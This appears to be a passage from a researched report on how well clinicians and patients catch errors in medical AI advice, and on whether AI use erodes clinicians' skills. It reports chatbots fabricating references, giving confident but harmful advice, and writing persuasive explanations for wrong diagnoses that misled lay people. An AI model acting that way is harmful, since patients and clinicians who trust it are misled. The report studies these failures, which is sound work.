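In the same clinics, officers failed to follow 22% of the safe alerts and followed 60% of the unsafe ones at least in part. They rejected a larger share of the unsafe alerts (40%) than of the safe ones (22%), so they had some ability to tell the two apart, although the 40% is based on only 42 alerts.

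The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In most of these (487), the officer had followed the AI's advice in part; in 214 the officer had not followed it, and in 15 had followed it fully. The usual complaint was that the officer had not made full use of the advice.

An earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to open themselves, had similarly mixed results. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which officers had used it. In 62% of them, the officers made no changes in response to the AI. But the AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and the harmful part appeared in the final record in 67 of these (58%). Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

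Agweyu and colleagues find it worrying that officers took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in 37 of the reviewers' harm ratings the AI's error was failing to mention an important possible diagnosis. An officer who had not thought of that diagnosis either would count as adopting the omission just by leaving the record unchanged. The officer would still have failed to notice the error, but the AI may not have affected what the officer did.

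### Can a reviewer tell who was right?

The panel judged most responses unjustified by reading records, but an officer may have had a reason that was not recorded, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to afford a drug. It is hard to judge how much this matters from the Kenyan data alone, but a study in Nigeria compared reviewers who read the notes with doctors who examined the patients.

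*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 patient visits at two clinics in the city of Kano. At each visit, a community health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and then wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one was written after the LLM's feedback.

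The health workers said the feedback improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians saw almost no improvement, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes for 59 patients to academic physicians who had not met them. These patients were chosen because the clinic's physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the original and revised plans. The academic physicians found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. In the clinic physicians' ratings for the same patients, the drop was about 4 points, which could easily be chance.

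Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more active treatment. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risk better, or the physicians at the clinic may have known that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the pills. The study cannot show which group was right.

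Laboratory tests, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, provide little evidence in the AI's favour. After its feedback, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one (4%) was positive, while broad testing of patients with relevant symptoms found signs of anaemia in 11%. The AI did lead them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

The health workers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Abaluck and colleagues counted a suggestion as good if it would bring the plan closer to the physician's and bad if it would move the plan further away. The health workers followed 37% of the good suggestions and 34% of the bad ones. The measure is crude, because a suggestion can differ from the physician's plan and still be sound, and because GPT-5 classified the suggestions. But the gap should have been much larger if the health workers had been choosing well.

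The clinicians also seldom reported the AI's mistakes. They recorded an error in 0.5% of visits, although 56% of them agreed in a final survey that the feedback had contained errors. They had to fill in an explanation for each error they reported, which may have put them off. A clinic that relied on these reports would have overestimated the AI's accuracy.

The 71.6% from the Kenyan trial is therefore probably too high an estimate of how often officers were wrong, but they weren't necessarily right most of the time. The panel rated nine in ten alerts as safe, and officers probably didn't have an unrecorded reason every time they left one of those alerts partly or wholly unanswered.

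### What coaching changed

Penda had already studied AI Consult in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results seem to conflict with the later trial's because the two studies measured different things. Physicians identified the errors in the 2025 study by reading visit records, and the later trial also found better records. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits in 2025, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the 2025 study and took part in the analysis.

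The 2025 study is more informative about under-reliance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. At first the share was 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% after the coaching began.

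This kind of coaching can reduce under-reliance on the AI, but it may encourage over-reliance. Clinicians who are ranked on clearing red alerts have a reason to comply even with a wrong one, because any unresolved alert counts against them. The approach makes sense only while nearly all the alerts are correct.

It also does nothing about problems the AI misses. Among visits where the last signal on treatment was green, whether or not the clinician could see it, the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in 34%. The exact figure is uncertain because two physicians who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but a green signal still did not reliably mean that the treatment was right.

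### The clinician as the last check

In the review of Kenyan red alerts, officers did not follow 17 pieces of unsafe advice and 206 pieces of safe advice. Their refusals did more good than harm only if following an unsafe alert is, on average, at least 12 times as harmful as ignoring a safe one. This could be true, since a dangerous drug can do far more damage than a missed refinement to a plan, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also relies on the panel's ratings, and the Nigerian results suggest that reviewers who see only the notes rate AI too generously.

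With better AI, officers would refuse even more safe alerts for each unsafe one they stopped. If only four alerts in 1,000 were unsafe and officers refused advice at the same rates, they would refuse one or two unsafe alerts and more than 200 safe ones. This is the strongest support in these studies for the view that human review can make care worse.

But no group in any of these trials received care from AI alone, and the clinicians did more than check the AI's advice. They also examined the patients and wrote the descriptions that the AI read. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's own choices. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan. A clinician can also turn sound advice into an error. In one Nigerian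 case, the LLM advised the health worker to confirm malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, but the revised plan would have treated them without confirming it.

Most of these studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. Newer models may make fewer errors, but people will not necessarily become better at finding them. The larger gap in the evidence is that the participants were mostly junior clinicians, trainees, clinical officers and community health workers. Experienced specialists might catch more errors. Ashoo notes that the US Federation of State Medical Boards already holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. That position is easier to defend if physicians can find the errors they are held responsible for. On the present evidence, clinicians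 catch some AI errors, miss many and also reject good advice, so a hospital should not assume that their review removes most of the errors in an AI output.

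## Can patients check what AI tells them about their health?

Clinicians miss many AI errors even though they have medical training and can examine the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home usually has no such training. A pharmacist, a nurse or the patient may also catch a mistake that a doctor misses, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer after the person who asked.

Patients also control what the AI knows about their case. A doctor asks about things the patient did not think to mention, while a chatbot works from what the person types unless it asks for more. But patients can tell it things that no record contains, such as that the 82-year-old man buys ibuprofen at the supermarket. The cardiology patient whose draft note said "continue chemotherapy" would have known that it was wrong. Patients are well placed to check facts about their own lives, but not medical claims.

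### Chatbots against ordinary search

The best test of whether LLMs help the public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults published in *Nature Medicine*. It used ten scenarios that could arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

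The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants chose a next step and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right step about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

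The data date from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Few search engines showed AI summaries then, so the comparison with search may also give a different result now. The participants weren't ill, and they had every relevant symptom listed for them. A sick person has to work out which sensations matter, but also has more reason to take care over the answer.

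### Where the conversations broke down

Information was lost both during the conversations and in participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they were given the full scenario. Participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answer in at least about half of the conversations where one came up.

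Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

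The models also made mistakes. Two people given a scenario about bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, though only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

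The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking at random. A model with more medical knowledge would not solve this problem unless it also gave people a clearer answer.

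Developers could easily miss both problems in testing. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might help people who cannot tell which suggestion is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The detailed figures here come from the preprint, and Columbia DBMI gives the same main results for the published version.

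Members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-reading AI gave a verdict on each photograph, and was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, a set of similar images, or a plain-language explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images.

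AI assistance raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong.

| What people saw with the AI's verdict | Change when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
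| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations helped overall because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses stayed the same, explanations would produce more accurate judgements than the AI's verdict alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy counts all errors equally, and a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. Most of the public's improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

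GPT-4V wrote explanations for the image-reading AI's diagnoses, including the wrong ones. In one case, the AI classified a harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma and the mole was somewhat irregular, so a lay person who checked the explanation against the mole would have found that it fit. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

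The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses after seeing photographs of various skin diseases, without any patient history. Without AI, they put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because physicians can test an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form their initial opinion.

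That account is plausible, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right, though the difference was modest. The study therefore doesn't overturn the finding from the trial with planted errors that wrong advice clearly lowered physicians' scores.

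### Half the answers problematic

Patients' ability to check AI answers matters more if those answers are often wrong. In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each in February 2025. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead lay people to choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

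The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition, and worded the questions to push the models towards bad advice. The figure of one half therefore does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The models are also nearly two years old. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) covers more typical questions about primary care. Physicians rated 888 answers from four chatbots. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

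The *BMJ Open* audit found that chatbots wrote confidently and with few caveats whether or not the answer was sound, so a confident tone is not a reliable sign of accuracy. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and none produced a fully accurate list of references.

### Disclaimers and emergency advice

OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately. But OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Americans turning to AI when they first feel unwell and need to know whether a symptom is urgent. A general disclaimer can't tell them that, so they depend on the chatbot's answer about their own case.

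Ramaswamy and colleagues' January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health is known for finding that the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Their supplementary data show that this figure comes from 64 responses about two illnesses. The chatbot underrated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recommended the emergency department every time.

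The rate across all six emergencies is 17%, but it depends just as much on which illnesses the researchers picked. The differences between the illnesses are more informative. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but was less reliable when the danger lay in how an illness was developing, which is also when patients are least likely to recognise it unaided. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that the tool made for physicians was more cautious.

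ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of responses where the right advice was to stay at home. When the message contained only symptoms and history, it did so in 61 of 64 responses. People who are told to see a doctor for every sore throat may stop taking the advice seriously.

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the asthma and ketoacidosis cases to six other models in the original format, the models underrated the urgency of 8 of 48, all of them asthma cases. When the models could write freely, 60% of their answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A careful telephone nurse might reply the same way, but this works only if the patient checks the right thing and understands what they find.

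The chatbot's suicide safeguard was less reliable. In high-risk conversations, the chatbot should show a message directing the user to 988, the US crisis line. The message appeared in 16 of 96 responses to the three highest-risk scenarios (17%) and 25 of 128 to the other four (20%), which suggests that the alerts had little relationship to risk. However, one of the researchers describes them as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

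OpenAI has changed its models since then, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in June that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. These are the right things to improve, but the claim still needs an independent test like the one in January.

### Source links and medical records

Patients don't need medical knowledge to check whether a linked page exists. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a 2026 test on questions about the skin condition rosacea, found that ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Patients have good reason to distrust an answer with a dead link,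 but a working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim or applies to them.

Access to medical records could make up for what patients forget to mention. US users can now connect hospital records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, then correct their lists of conditions and medicines. The man with the supermarket ibuprofen could add it, but this would change only his ChatGPT profile, so his doctor would still have the old list. ChatGPT also doesn't always use the connected data. OpenAI suggests adding "@Health" to a message to make this more likely, so a patient who leaves it out may get a general answer and mistake it for a personal one.

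More data does not always make the advice safer. In the January test, which used typed-in results rather than connected records, adding vital signs and laboratory values made the chatbot more accurate overall. But it underestimated ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it had test results as well as symptoms, and called some of those results reassuring. It never did this when it had only symptoms. In one of the suicide scenarios, the crisis message appeared in all 16 responses without the added data and in none of the 16 with it.

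### What a patient can reasonably do

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has a sore left calf. In a poor exchange, she asks a chatbot whether it could be a pulled muscle. The chatbot correctly says it could and suggests rest and ice. She goes to bed reassured, but the answer covered only the one harmless cause she asked about.

In a better exchange, she writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since yesterday and she doesn't remember injuring it. She adds that she flew home from Singapore three days ago and takes the contraceptive pill. She asks what could cause this, which causes would be dangerous, how soon a doctor should see her and what else the chatbot needs to know. The chatbot asks about chest pain and breathlessness. She has neither, and it advises her to see someone the same day because she may have a blood clot. She looks up leg clots on the NHS website, finds her symptoms there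 and phones her doctor.

She had to describe what had happened, ask an open question and compare the answer with a source that the chatbot didn't write. She could do this without knowing that long flights and the pill raise the risk of a clot. The comparison matters because open questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers in the *BMJ Open* audit.

Many people who ask about a sore leg would not mention that they take the contraceptive pill, because nothing about the symptom suggests that contraception is relevant. A chatbot can make up for this by asking about medicines. Advice to "think critically" does not solve the problem, because the patient doesn't know what information is missing.

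Patients also cannot reasonably be expected to judge an AI's medical reasoning, because even poor explanations persuaded lay people in the dermatology study. An AI's confidence is no better a guide, although one participant in Bean and colleagues' study relied on an AI that "seemed pretty confident". It may help a little if patients decide what they think before asking the AI. In the dermatology study, more lay people deferred completely to the AI when they saw its verdict first, but the difference could have been due to chance.

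A simpler rule is to be more suspicious of reassurance than of warnings. If the chatbot had told the woman to wait two weeks, she would still have had good reason to phone, because an unnecessary call does much less harm than a missed clot. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise people with symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or confusion to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot.

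### When the alternative is no advice

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, up from 230 million in January 2026. Many of them can't easily see a doctor. They may have no insurance, no clinic nearby or a three-week wait for an appointment. A chatbot answers immediately, at any hour, and can take follow-up questions. For someone who would otherwise get no advice, it is useful if it does more good than harm, even if it isn't as good as a doctor.

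Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. People also use chatbots for tasks other than diagnosis. ChatGPT users send between 1.5 and 2 million messages a week about health insurance, and others ask for test results to be explained in plain words or for a list of questions to take to an appointment. A mistake in these tasks is less likely to be dangerous, and a doctor may still correct it at the visit.

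The main evidence on the other side comes from the control group in Bean and colleagues' study. People with an internet connection can often use a search engine and a good public website instead of a chatbot, and the LLMs of 2024 did no better than those. But the control group usually chose the wrong next step too, so newer chatbots may well do better than ordinary search.

The access argument is weakest when a chatbot persuades someone with a serious illness to stay at home. Even people without a regular doctor can often reach an emergency department, so false reassurance can leave them worse off than no advice. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports a lawsuit in Florida in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lung.

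People without a doctor are also the least likely to have someone correct the chatbot later. In the dermatology study, the lay participants who never overruled a wrong verdict had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). The people who most need a chatbot's help may therefore be the least able to check it, and they depend most on the chatbot to ask for missing facts and recognise an emergency.

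## Does relying on AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

The dermatology study suggests that clinicians use their own skill to catch AI errors. If daily use of AI erodes that skill, human checks will weaken just as health systems come to depend on them.

The argument that relying on AI will weaken the skills needed to check it has three steps. First, checking an AI output takes skill that does not come from the AI. A doctor who could not have worked out a diagnosis can confirm that a citation exists, but will struggle to tell whether the diagnosis is right. Second, clinicians build and keep this skill by practising. Third, AI takes over the tasks on which they used to practise. For example, a doctor who reads and signs an AI's list of possible diagnoses gets no practice in thinking of them.

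The dermatology results support the first step, and the second is true of most skills, though some fade faster than others. The third depends on how people use the tool. Penda's clinical officers recorded their own diagnosis before AI Consult commented on it, so they still got practice at diagnosing.

In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling from "never skilling" and "misskilling". Suppose an LLM advises whether to prescribe blood thinners for each patient with atrial fibrillation at a clinic. An experienced doctor who stops weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding may become slow and unsure at it, which is deskilling. A trainee who has always had the LLM's advice may never learn to do it, which is never skilling. Another trainee may wrongly conclude from the LLM's answers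 that nobody needs to ask about over-the-counter painkillers, which is misskilling. The experienced doctor could probably recover the skill with practice. The trainee who never learned it would have to start from the beginning, and the one who learned a wrong rule would first have to find out that it was wrong.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

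In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

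Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The growths the doctors missed were probably mostly small. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist, points out in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that cancers and large polyps are more obvious than small growths. But there were too few cancers for the study to detect a modest change in how often doctors found them.

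### Did AI cause the fall?

The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the centres introduced the software to 1,382 after (648 without AI and 734 with it). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have found less because they were rushed or tired. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. If those patients filled slots that screening had used, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies.

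The suspension may also have changed the mix of patients. People from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. If the mix of patients had not changed, AI should have kept the rate at or above 28.4%, unless the doctors' own searching had worsened by more than the software could make up for. A change in the patients would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The three-point gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

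Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same numbers that the results of the many randomised trials in which AI raised detection may overstate its benefit. Those trials compare detection with AI to detection without it, and using AI may lower the unaided rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that any exaggeration depends on whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before performing the unaided procedures.

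Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also notes that the Polish study did not record withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter inspections could explain the lower detection. No comparable centre went without AI during the same months, so there is no way to know whether detection would have fallen anyway.

The fall was also uneven among the endoscopists. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. At their old rates, the 19 doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of whom were patients of the five women. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Siddique thinks this suggests that the best performers are most at risk, but Budzyń and colleagues warn that it could be regression to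 the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually good ones.

To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning counts against deskilling, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Someone used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less actively when no marks appear. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. An inattentive search is as bad for the patient as an unskilled one, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

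### Norway after the AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any loss of skill persists. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. It stands in for the adenoma detection rate, which requires a laboratory to examine the tissue.

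| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the same months | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Osmani's explanation, since attention can return faster than skill.

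The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the estimate ranges from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and a tool that people ignore is unlikely to weaken their skills. The AI did help the inexperienced endoscopists, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase also came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, also found no decline in unaided detection, but learning over time could have hidden a loss there too.

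In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning. The Polish study was the only one included that measured unaided performance after AI use. Sánchez classed its finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That rating is fair, and the Norwegian trial, which the review leaves out, is another reason for caution. Both studies are about spotting growths on a screen. The review includes no comparable study of doctors who use LLMs, so it is still unknown whether a year of reading AI-written diagnoses makes a doctor worse at diagnosis.

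### Students who have yet to learn

Many students now use AI while they are still learning to diagnose. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (2026) cites a survey of 438 students in Austria in which 80% had used AI for their studies. Such surveys are not evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning, as the paper notes.

Teng and colleagues tested how AI explanations affect students without clinical experience. Their 111 students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical placements. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw misleading ones, which often started from accurate facts and argued for a wrong answer. Students scored 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones,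 according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026).

In the misled group, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence almost equally, to an average of 1.9 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.4 without explanations.

The questions were evidently too hard for these students. A score of 21% is about what guessing among five options would produce, and the wrong answers from the group without explanations were spread roughly as they would be by guessing. The trial therefore shows how people respond to AI when they have almost none of the skill needed to check it. Oddly, correct explanations helped very little, though students who simply followed them should have scored far higher. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to one answer.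 The trial tested students only once, with the explanations in front of them, so it cannot show whether AI stops students from learning.

Students can do better with AI on other tasks. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomised trial, found that students with an LLM diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either students without one or the LLM alone. But this trial too measured what students could do with help, and they might not have learned anything they could use without it.

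In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 372 senior medical students in China at the start, middle and end of 12 months of hospital placements, during which the students used AI diagnostic tools under supervision. Students who used the tools more at the start reported better critical thinking a year later, after allowing for their starting scores. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with a critical thinking score 0.24 standard deviations higher. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of this link to AI literacy, the ability to understand and evaluate AI output, although their estimates (0.142 out of 0.237) imply 60%.

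The students rated their own AI use, AI literacy and critical thinking, and the researchers did not test their diagnoses. This is a serious weakness, because AI made students in Teng and colleagues' trial more confident even when it misled them. The survey would have counted a student who gained confidence but not skill as a success. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that conscientious students may both use the tools more and think more critically. The study also had no group that trained without AI.

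Ong and colleagues suggest that the survey and the trial may not conflict, because the surveyed students worked through real cases with senior doctors, while those in the trial read finished explanations by themselves. This is plausible, but neither study compared supervised students with unsupervised ones.

The most direct evidence on whether trainees acquire the skill comes from a study of six endoscopists, some of whom had trained with AI detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the endoscopists' later independent colonoscopies and found that those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. With only six people, differences in talent could easily explain this result, but it is the opposite of what the "never skilling" argument predicts.

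### Learning from a faulty AI

An AI system can also lead experienced doctors to false beliefs. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians decided how much of a drug to give to patients whom an AI had incorrectly classified by their sensitivity to it. Most physicians gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive and then judged the drug more effective in them. Their experience seemed to confirm the label because they had acted on it. Physicians who thought the system less reliable were influenced just as much.

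A doctor could carry a belief like this into later work without the AI. Warnings may help: *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that people adopted less of an AI's bias when they were warned, in a simulated task of classifying tissue samples by colour. However, the participants were 175 university students. Doctors know far more, which could help them either spot a false pattern or justify it.

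### Attempts to preserve skill

Hospitals have started to act on this concern before the evidence is settled. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that they are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before giving it to trainees.

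Siddique suggests that endoscopists may need to spend some time practising with the AI off. The Polish centres already had a similar schedule, with almost half of their later colonoscopies done without AI, and detection in those procedures still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it, though doctors who used AI every day might have lost more skill. Deliberate practice, in which doctors know they are training their attention and see their results, might also work better than just switching the software off.

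Clinicians can also make their own assessment before they see the AI's output, so that they keep practising during ordinary work. Trials have tested whether workflows like this improve decisions, but better decisions do not show that clinicians will be more skilled a year later.

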